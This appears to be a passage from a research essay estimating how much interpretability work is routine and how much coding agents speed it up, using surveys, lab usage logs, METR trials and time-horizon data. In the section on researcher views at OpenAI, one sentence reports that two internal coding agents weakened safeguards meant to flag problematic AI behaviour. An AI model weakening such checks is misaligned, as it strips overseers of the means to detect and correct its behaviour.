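Owen got only a few numbers, when he asked participants how much of their work could be taken over by an agent that could implement and run a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. One participant said this would automate 60% of their time, and four others broadly agreed. The remaining three thought it would save much less. One of them put it at "hours or days in a multi-month project", which would be 5% if it means three days out of 60.

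Another participant said debugging might be 70% of coding time if it included everything after the code first fails to work, which is a very wide definition. For someone who codes for half the week, that comes to 35% of working hours. The sycophancy budget has 15 hours of debugging and 15 of writing code, so debugging is half of its coding time.

Every participant expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it automated hypothesis creation or analysis. Engineering tasks are often repetitive, and a programmer can usually tell whether a fix has worked. A new hypothesis may have no close precedent in a model's training data, and interpreting a result means connecting it with earlier results and with the reason for running the experiment. Two participants predicted that within five years agents would implement experiments described in ordinary language, and by 2026 agents were already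 doing much of this. Two others expected AI to help mainly with routine programming.

One of the sceptics argued that when people try something new, writing the code shows them every decision they have to make, and they need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong later. If so, some coding time is also spent working out what the experiment is, and counting all coding as routine overstates p, perhaps by a lot in exploratory work. Owen recommended measuring researchers' time with screen recordings.

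### Programming time in other fields

The largest survey of how scientists use software dates back to late 2008, when Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues collected 1,972 usable responses from 40 countries. *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (2009) reports that respondents spent, on average, about 30% of their time developing software and 40% using it. The team had expected most scientists to spend less than a fifth of their time on each.

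Most development is probably routine in the sense used here. Using software can mean launching a simulation, which is routine, or studying its output, which is not. The two averages therefore suggest that p for these scientists is between about 30%, if none of their time using software is routine, and about 70%, if all of it is.

Hannay and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and *American Scientist* magazine, and people interested in software were probably more likely to reply. A fifth of the respondents described themselves as programmers. A later replication, *How do Scientists Develop Software*, surveyed 1,574 people who write R, a programming language for statistics. Everyone in this sample programs, and some may not be scientists, so it represents the average researcher even less well.

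Estimates of how much time professional programmers spend coding depend heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which collects several such studies, cites a 2024 survey by the market research firm IDC that found developers spend 16% of their time on application development. A 2025 survey of 3,500 people by the software company Atlassian gave the same figure. Other research puts the share above 60% when it includes debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and similar work. Another study observed 78 professionals for 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time trying to understand programs. The broad definition is closer to p, which also counts debugging. But these figures may not carry over to research, because company developers maintain large shared programs for years, while much research code is used for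 only one paper.

Interpretability probably involves more programming than science in general. A biologist may spend weeks growing cells, whereas an interpretability researcher can observe almost nothing about a model's activations without running code. Experiments on small models also take little compute, so researchers run more of them and have to configure, debug and plot each one. But researchers write less of the code themselves now that free libraries can load a model, record its activations and intervene in its computation in a few lines.

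Those libraries have created some routine work of their own. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *MURANO* that researchers often have to load a model, record activations, attribute a behaviour to components, intervene and evaluate the result in a single study. Existing libraries tend to specialise in different steps, so researchers may have to convert one library's output into a form another accepts. MURANO, a free framework built on top of those libraries, is meant to remove that work. The paper does not measure how long the conversion takes, but the conversion is clearly work with a fixed goal.

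### Counting authors

Large interpretability papers sometimes list what each author did. The best example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The paper has 26 authors, and its contribution statement separates infrastructure, tooling and core algorithmic work from the results.

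The infrastructure part names 14 of the 26 authors, or 54%. Two of the 14 are there only because they helped with a team-wide clean-up of the code, and leaving them out gives 12, or 46%. The results part credits another author, Craig Citro, with scaling up tools to handle millions of features, and adding him to the 14 gives 15, or 58%.

None of these percentages estimates p. The results part names 24 authors, 92% of the total, because 12 people appear in both parts. The statement does not record how any of them divided their time. A count of people gives Edward Rees and Adly Templeton equal weight, though Rees appears once, for helping to add support for images, and Templeton appears repeatedly, for splitting the SAE across several chips, collecting activations, loading data quickly, drawing plots and dealing with failed tests.

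A hypothetical example shows that the author count is weak evidence of how much time went into infrastructure. The example assumes that the two authors named only under infrastructure, one of whom also led the whole project, spent all their time on infrastructure, and that the 12 not named there spent none.

| Further assumptions | Infrastructure's share of hours |
|---|---|
| Everyone worked equal hours, and the 12 people in both parts spent a fifth of theirs on infrastructure | 17% |
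| Everyone worked equal hours, and those 12 spent four-fifths on infrastructure | 45% |
| Those 12 spent four-fifths on infrastructure, and the 12 not named there worked only a quarter as many hours as everyone else | 68% |

The same contribution statement could fit all three rows. Infrastructure also includes work that isn't routine. For example, Trenton Bricken's proposal to change how the SAE's training penalised active features was a research idea that became one of the bigger improvements, but it comes under infrastructure. The results part also includes a lot of plotting, running experiments and making diagrams.

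The author list also leaves people out. Templeton and colleagues thank the teams that trained Claude 3 Sonnet and those that supported the computing cluster. Counting their hours would give a much larger engineering share than counting only the interpretability team's.

Job titles are no better as a measure, because counting research engineers would miss the coding that scientists do and include the research that engineers do. One of Owen's participants told him that "most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering". In a write-up of a recorded discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, Strad reports that the team's scientists and engineers worked closely together and did not form two separate groups.

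### Small models, large models and theory

The routine share also depends on the kind of project. Work on a small model can fit on one graphics card. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how researchers used to find circuits in such models. They chose a behaviour, prepared examples of it and decided how finely to divide the model. Then they ran many patching experiments to eliminate as many components and connections as possible, often repeating this with slightly different data or a different division.

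One of the paper's examples is a study of how a model completes a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. The researchers needed a second set of sentences that did not favour any particular ending. Designing that set took judgement, but the patching was much more mechanical. A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) has 144 heads to patch, before anyone tests the connections between them. The paper automated this search with an ordinary algorithm. A circuit project begun in 2024 could therefore have had a smaller routine share than one begun in 2022, even if neither used a coding agent.

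SAE work needs far more engineering on a production model than on a small one. Eight months before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, the same team had shown that SAEs worked on a single-layer model. For the Sonnet paper, they trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features. According to Strad, the team considered the mathematics of SAEs fairly simple and the distributed computing hard. The earlier SAEs needed only one graphics processor, but the new ones had to run across many, and somebody had to work out how to divide the parameters between them.

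Shuffling the data became a bottleneck. Training examples need to be in random order, or the network may learn patterns from the order itself. Shuffling a small dataset is easy, but the team had petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, and the shuffle took up a growing share of each experiment's time. Eventually they stopped to design a new method. They also built a system for managing cluster jobs that depended on one another, regularly ran a standard set of SAEs to catch accidental changes in performance, and rebuilt their visualisations to handle millions of features.

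Much of that work had a settled goal, such as shuffling the data quickly, but deciding when to do it was harder. Strad reports that the researchers often had to choose between writing code to get a quick answer and building it properly so that later experiments could reuse it. Choosing well is partly a research judgement, because it depends on knowing which experiments are likely to come next.

The routine share also changes once the tools exist. Templeton and colleagues say that an SAE has to be trained only once, after which finding features for a new purpose is fast and usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. Suppose a first project takes 1,000 hours, 700 of them routine, and 500 of those go into tools that the next project can reuse. If the second project is otherwise the same, it takes 500 hours and its routine share is 40% instead of 70%.

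Conceptual work has the smallest routine share. Turner didn't code at all on his theory days. John Wentworth, another of the ten researchers in *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, spent some days working through formulas on a whiteboard while a colleague asked him for clarifications and examples. A theoretical interpretability paper might still need a small experiment and a few figures, but its routine share could easily be below 20%.

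### Low, middle and high estimates of p

No source gives a routine share for interpretability, so the three estimates below are inferences from this evidence. They apply to an empirical project by a small team working on an existing model, before coding agents came into use. Each estimate is the share of hours spent on engineering of any kind, multiplied by the fraction of those hours in which the goal was already fixed.

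| Estimate | Engineering share of hours | Fraction with a fixed goal | p | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 75% | about 30% | 1.4 |
| Middle | 60% | 85% | about 50% | 2 |
| High | 75% | 95% | about 70% | 3.3 |

The low estimate assumes either a project with a short implementation phase, like the 35% case built from Turner's and Perez's descriptions, or researchers who have many meetings. It also allows for much of the sceptic's objection by assuming that a quarter of the engineering time is spent working out what the experiment should be.

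The middle estimate puts engineering slightly above the 53% in the four-month version of that calculation, because Turner's coding hours probably leave out some data preparation. The 85% is close to the 82% from the strict count of the sycophancy project, which kept 49 of its 60 routine hours. The resulting 50% is lower than both the 60% in that project's budget and the 60% that one of Owen's participants gave for well-defined experiments.

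In the high estimate, every day of the project looks like one of Turner's most code-heavy empirical days. This could happen if a supervisor supplies the question and the team has to build most of its own tools. In that case, nearly all the engineering has a fixed goal. A first attempt to train SAEs on a production model could exceed this estimate, and a mainly conceptual project would fall below the low estimate.

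Most of the uncertainty in p comes from the engineering share. If the fraction with a fixed goal stays at 85%, moving the engineering share from 40% to 75% raises p from 34% to 64%. If the engineering share stays at 60%, moving the fixed-goal fraction from 75% to 95% raises p only from 45% to 57%. Screen recordings from a few dozen projects would narrow down the engineering share fairly well. The fixed-goal fraction is harder to measure, because somebody would have to ask the researchers, while they were still working, whether they already knew what they wanted the code to do.

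## Laboratory records of what researchers give to coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs of the work their staff delegate to coding agents. These logs are more useful for estimating s, the factor by which agents speed up routine work, than for estimating the routine share p. They record which jobs researchers delegate and how often the agents finish them. They cannot settle p because they don't record how people would have spent their hours without agents.

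### How much the agents run

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the hours its agents ran, counting agents that ran at the same time separately, and treated every eight hours as a workday, so the figure means 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the total hours its people worked. Fortune (2026) misread the new figure as more than three days of research output for each day that human researchers work. A single agent running day and night for each researcher would bring the figure to 3.0, regardless of what it achieved.

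An agent's running time can overstate or understate the human work it replaces. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours may replace perhaps half an hour of work by a researcher who would have glanced at the curve ten times, while one that writes an analysis script in five minutes may save someone an afternoon. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

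Usage has grown quickly since then. In its November follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI put running time at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, it rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson estimated the recent rate in the title by fitting growth trends that could change pace partway through.

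Spending can rise without any more work getting done. For example, a researcher who moves the same jobs to a model that costs twice as much doubles the bill. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI gave the switch to more expensive models as one possible reason for the increase, along with changes in how the models behave and in the software around them.

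OpenAI also earns money when customers run agents for longer. *The work now within reach*, its essay about its business, repeats the 3.1 figure soon after explaining that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. That incentive may explain why a measure of consumption gets so much attention, but it is no reason to think the number is wrong.

### What the agents work on

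OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list to sort its agents' tokens by type of work. In January 2026, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small part of the output.

These records measure work in tokens rather than hours, so they don't show how much of the research is routine. But the growth of technical help and monitoring suggests that agents now do routine work beyond writing code, including some of the debugging and run-watching that take up 25 hours in the sycophancy budget. The small planning share is harder to interpret, since agents may plan badly or researchers may prefer to plan for themselves.

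People's requests for help provide evidence that does not depend on token counts. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Daily posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. More reliable infrastructure could explain part of the decline, but employees also told the company that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

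The gain here is probably larger in elapsed time than in labour. Suppose a run crashes on a shared cluster and the researcher waits half a day for a colleague to reply with a ten-minute fix. If an agent finds the fix in twenty minutes, the project saves only the colleague's ten minutes of labour but resumes almost half a day sooner.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

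The mix of experiments may also have changed. After new security rules took effect on 7 August, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop. If the replacement runs were smaller, the number of experiments could rise without anyone learning more.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports a similar result at software companies. Researchers who studied more than 700 firms found that coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms shipped.

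### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are a better guide to time saved than running time is. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether each delegated task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the most recent six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

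In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures suggest that agents needed a good deal of direction.

The November report counts a task as a success only if an agent finished it without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI had updated its method by then, so these rates are not directly comparable with the September ones.

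Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for users.

Part of the improvement over time could come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own figures. Researchers benefit from learning to delegate well, but that doesn't make the remaining tasks easier to automate.

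The September method also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 35 of the other 70. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in exploratory work, where the researcher may not know what a correct answer looks like.

To see how such rates affect s, suppose every routine job takes three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher either does the job from scratch or spends another half-hour helping the agent finish it.

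| Jobs finished unaided | s if people redo every failure | s if help rescues half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| 46% | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| 79% | 2.65 | 3.46 |

If half the work is routine, the October rate of 46% makes the whole project 1.17 to 1.35 times as fast. The half-hours are assumptions, and many routine jobs take less than three hours, which agents probably finish more often. But even an agent that never failed would give an s of only 6 here, because somebody would still spend half an hour on each three-hour job. For an s of 10, people could spend no more than 18 minutes on each.

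### What researchers would give up to keep them

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would trade for access to frontier coding agents over three months. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, each remaining person does the work of 1.67 people without agents. Under Amdahl's law, agents must speed up at least 40% of the work to produce that gain. This reading is generous because the smaller team would keep all its computing power, and a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output. Researchers who have rebuilt their habits around agents would also suffer more from suddenly losing them than from never having had them. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to act on their answer.

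The same people would give up a smaller percentage of their computing power than of their headcount. This suggests that computing power limits OpenAI's researchers more than labour does, at least at the margin. If so, saving labour shortens a project less than the labour figures imply.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", machine output that looks finished but is poor. Slop wastes time because somebody has to read it to find out that it is poor. In October, OpenAI disclosed a worse failure, in which two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

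When interviewees discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. So planning's tiny share of the August token counts may already be a poor measure of what agents contribute.

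In a November figure, contributions that OpenAI classified as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, measured in workweeks. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The figure measures where people directed their effort, so it does not show whether each of them got more done or whether safety research sped up.

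### Anthropic's engineers and researchers

Anthropic studied its own technical staff in 2025 using a survey, interviews and usage logs. *Anthropic Study* (2025) summarizes the results. Staff used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. According to the logs, Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, roughly twice as many as six months earlier.

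Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including documentation and exploratory work that had not been worthwhile before. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, about 16% of everything they did was new. Taking that out of a 50% increase in output leaves roughly 26% more of the work they would have done anyway. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of work as shares of output, but 26% is a better guide than 50% to how much sooner a planned project would finish.

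In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked employees to estimate from memory how much of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier. The answers were in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who went from 39% to 41% would move up a whole band. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and people may hesitate to tell their employer that its main product hardly helps them when their name is on the answer. Anthropic also asked which team each person was on and how far their role was research or engineering, so it could report separate figures for interpretability staff. Those would be far more useful here than the company-wide average.

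Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports a different measure. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to rate how far AI automates each kind of task in the company's model research, and weights the tasks by human working time. The share of work at level 4, where Claude leads and a person supervises, rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that no task had reached full autonomy.

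Because the weights are based on working time, this index comes closer to a share of hours than OpenAI's token counts do. Its weakness is in how the tasks were rated. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. The results also depend heavily on definitions. In 2025 the staff thought they could fully delegate up to a fifth of their work, yet by the index, Claude led almost none of the work in February 2026. The agents are very unlikely to have got worse in between, so the two methods must be measuring different things.

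METR, an outside organisation, studied whether all this activity makes Anthropic's models improve faster. It spent eleven weeks examining the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

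This is much better evidence than running time because it concerns results and comes from outside the company. But it isn't a controlled comparison, and few readers can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

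### Academic scientists

Scientists outside the AI companies use these systems differently. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's science-related messages. What people appear to use AI for depends largely on which product is studied, because company agent logs are full of code and university chat logs are full of manuscripts.

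The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring a field. Once they were developing a particular research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to critique or refine it. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. They probably checked the output more than a third of the time, because the chats don't show when a scientist reran an analysis or looked up a reference.

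Almost all of the 250 scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the question was hypothetical. Respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether AI would bring it sooner. Their answers are forecasts, so they can't show that research has already become faster.

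*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey at Google, found that scientists reported already saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speed-up of about 1.21 times. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output, as one would expect if AI sped up some stages of research but not others.

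Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude and includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up science. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI would handle 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, if scientists made full use of what it can already do. In the computer science scenario, research output is 1.96 times its current level. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to remove 49% of the hours to achieve this, which is close to the middle estimate of 50% for p. The agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic's figure differs from p because it covers any task AI can do, including reading and writing, and it comes from a company modelling the value of its own product.

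Actual use falls well short of that scenario. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists use Claude most on tasks where it already performs well and less on the problems they find hardest. Computer scientists are 4.3% of researchers worldwide but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code. Interpretability researchers probably have more in common with them than with the average academic.

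### Interpretability compared with the laboratories' other work

The findings on debugging and technical help are probably the ones that apply best to this field. Interpretability researchers deal with crashed jobs and mismatched libraries, as other AI researchers do, and they can usually tell whether a fix has worked. University researchers may gain more than OpenAI's staff, since many of them have never had a support team to ask.

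The 79% and 25% success rates matter more for large projects than for small ones. Someone who trains SAEs on a large model has long runs to watch, so an agent that can watch them is valuable. The two researchers in the sycophancy project have almost nothing to monitor, because their 480 probes train in seconds. They don't write serving code either, because free libraries already load their model and record its activations. A team that wants activations from a production model may have to change the code that serves it, and OpenAI's agents usually failed at that kind of work without help.

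The evidence on overall research pace applies less well to interpretability. People who train models can compare a new version with the old one on a benchmark, and METR measured Anthropic's progress this way. Interpretability has no equivalent score for whether an explanation is right. Models could therefore improve twice as fast while people's understanding of them speeds up, slows down or continues at the same pace.

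Cost may also limit how far the usage figures apply outside OpenAI. At $2,400 a day in list prices, a researcher would use $16,800 worth of agents over the 56 hours, or seven working days, of labour left in the sycophancy project after automation. OpenAI pays its own costs rather than list prices, but most university groups would have to be much more selective about what they delegate. They could still get a good part of the benefit, since the median OpenAI researcher was using a quarter as much in August, and a small study of a downloaded model needs far fewer agents than developing a new one.

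## Trials of how much coding agents speed up skilled work

The speed-up on routine work, s, compares how long a job takes a person without agents to how much human time the same job takes with them. Company logs contain only the time with agents. The time without agents can't be estimated by comparing the jobs people gave to agents with the jobs they kept, because people hand over the work that agents are good at. If a researcher delegates every plot and debugs the training code by hand, the delegated jobs will be quicker, but plots would be quicker than debugging even without agents.

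In a fair comparison, skilled people do part of their work without agents and don't choose which part. METR has run two such trials with software developers, randomly assigning whether a developer could use AI on each task.

### Open-source developers with and without AI

The first trial used the AI tools of February to June 2025. Its 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. When the rules allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which makes s about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%.

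Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment of it matters more. They had just finished the work and knew their projects well, but still got the direction of the effect wrong.

The setting was also difficult for AI. METR examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. Someone who maintains a team's shared code for training SAEs is in much the same position as these developers. A researcher writing a new script for one paper has less existing code to fit in with and would probably have gained more from the same tools.

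METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), which gives an s of 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61). For the new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), which gives an s of 1.04.

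Both intervals include no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than its estimates suggest, because many of them had become unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

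A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 36.2, so s is 1.55. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, s is only 1.05.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to follow the rules. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how much time each had taken. If the clock keeps running while the developer does something else, it overstates the human time spent with AI, which makes s look too small.

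Other problems biased the estimates in a less clear direction. A few developers said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests under the two conditions, or took on different kinds of task once they had agents. Two versions of a task can therefore take the same time but differ in value. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. The estimates do include all the time a task took, including any the developer spent reading and correcting AI code.

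### One research task, two models

After this trial, METR considered alternative designs, including giving everyone the same fixed task. It tried a version of that design in a pilot study for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

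People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. The design also fits the definition of s unusually well, because it counts active human hours and the task has a fixed goal, to make a given script faster.

But the 1.8 measures the gain from one model to a better one, so finding s also requires the speedup from the weaker model. The 1.22 from the returning open-source developers is a rough estimate of that, and multiplying the two gives an s of about 2.2. This could be too low, since the developers withheld some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and much of their work predated Opus 4.6. It could also be too high for ordinary research code. On an optimisation task, the first improvements are usually the easiest, so a slightly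 better result late in the day can correspond to hours of extra work. Debugging a probe doesn't have these diminishing returns, because the code either reads the right token or it doesn't.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress describes how difficult a task agents can complete on their own. To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task in a large collection takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

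P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% reliability, which are much shorter. If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than seven hours.

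In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

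On optimisation tasks, people and agents can keep improving a result as long as someone pays them, so a single completion time means little. METR (2026) proposed comparing them at equal cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. In METR's illustration, the agent improves the result more than the human below that budget, and less above it. A laboratory that wants to train SAEs faster could use this figure to decide how much to spend on agents before asking an engineer to take over.

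The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not the time it spends on them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't imply any particular value of s, because s also depends on how long people take to describe the job, check it and repair the failures. A tenfold longer horizon should raise s somewhat, because a researcher can describe one long job instead of ten short ones, but it won't multiply s by ten.

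The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's reliability varies widely. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learns to recognise the first group can delegate those tasks with little risk and save far more time than if every task had a 50% chance of success.

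The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits other statistical models to METR's public data, and one of them predicts the agents' successes better overall than the standard curve. The rate of growth is therefore better established than the claim that any particular AI model can do 27 hours of work.

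Agents also do worse where no program can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

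Designing an evaluation has a lot in common with designing the controls for a probing experiment, since in both a person has to imagine how a good score could arise for the wrong reason. These results are a reason not to extend the 27-hour figure to the non-routine part of an interpretability project. They are less relevant to plots, sweeps and data preparation, which are closer to the tasks that programs can score.

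### What researchers estimate for themselves

The speed-ups reported in surveys are larger than those measured in the trials. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR defined speed as the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The speed question comes closer to measuring s, and the value question comes closer to measuring the effect on a whole project, but both rely on respondents' judgement of what would have happened without AI.

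Anthropic has asked its own heavy users how much coding agents speed up their work. A comment quoted in wunan's post on the forum LessWrong gives their median estimate as a twofold speed-up and the mean as more than threefold, so a minority must have reported very large gains. The commenter suspected that the numbers were inflated. Another participant didn't believe them, and cited the 2025 trial in which developers misjudged their own speed.

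Small surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the case and agreed with its conclusion, but thought the survey provided little evidence for it because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

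The 2025 trial doesn't justify subtracting 40 percentage points from every later estimate. Its participants had only moderate experience with AI. People who have since worked with agents every day may judge their own speed-up better, or worse if they've forgotten how long tasks used to take. Based on the trials, a reported threefold speed-up seems to be in the upper part of the plausible range for early 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people using late-2026 models with people working without AI.

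### From a finished task to a finished project

METR's test tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project might need only 20 minutes. An agent that completes the task saves that person at most 20 minutes, and explaining the task to the agent could take ten of those. This helps explain why agents can have long time horizons yet bring only modest gains to developers who had known their code for years.

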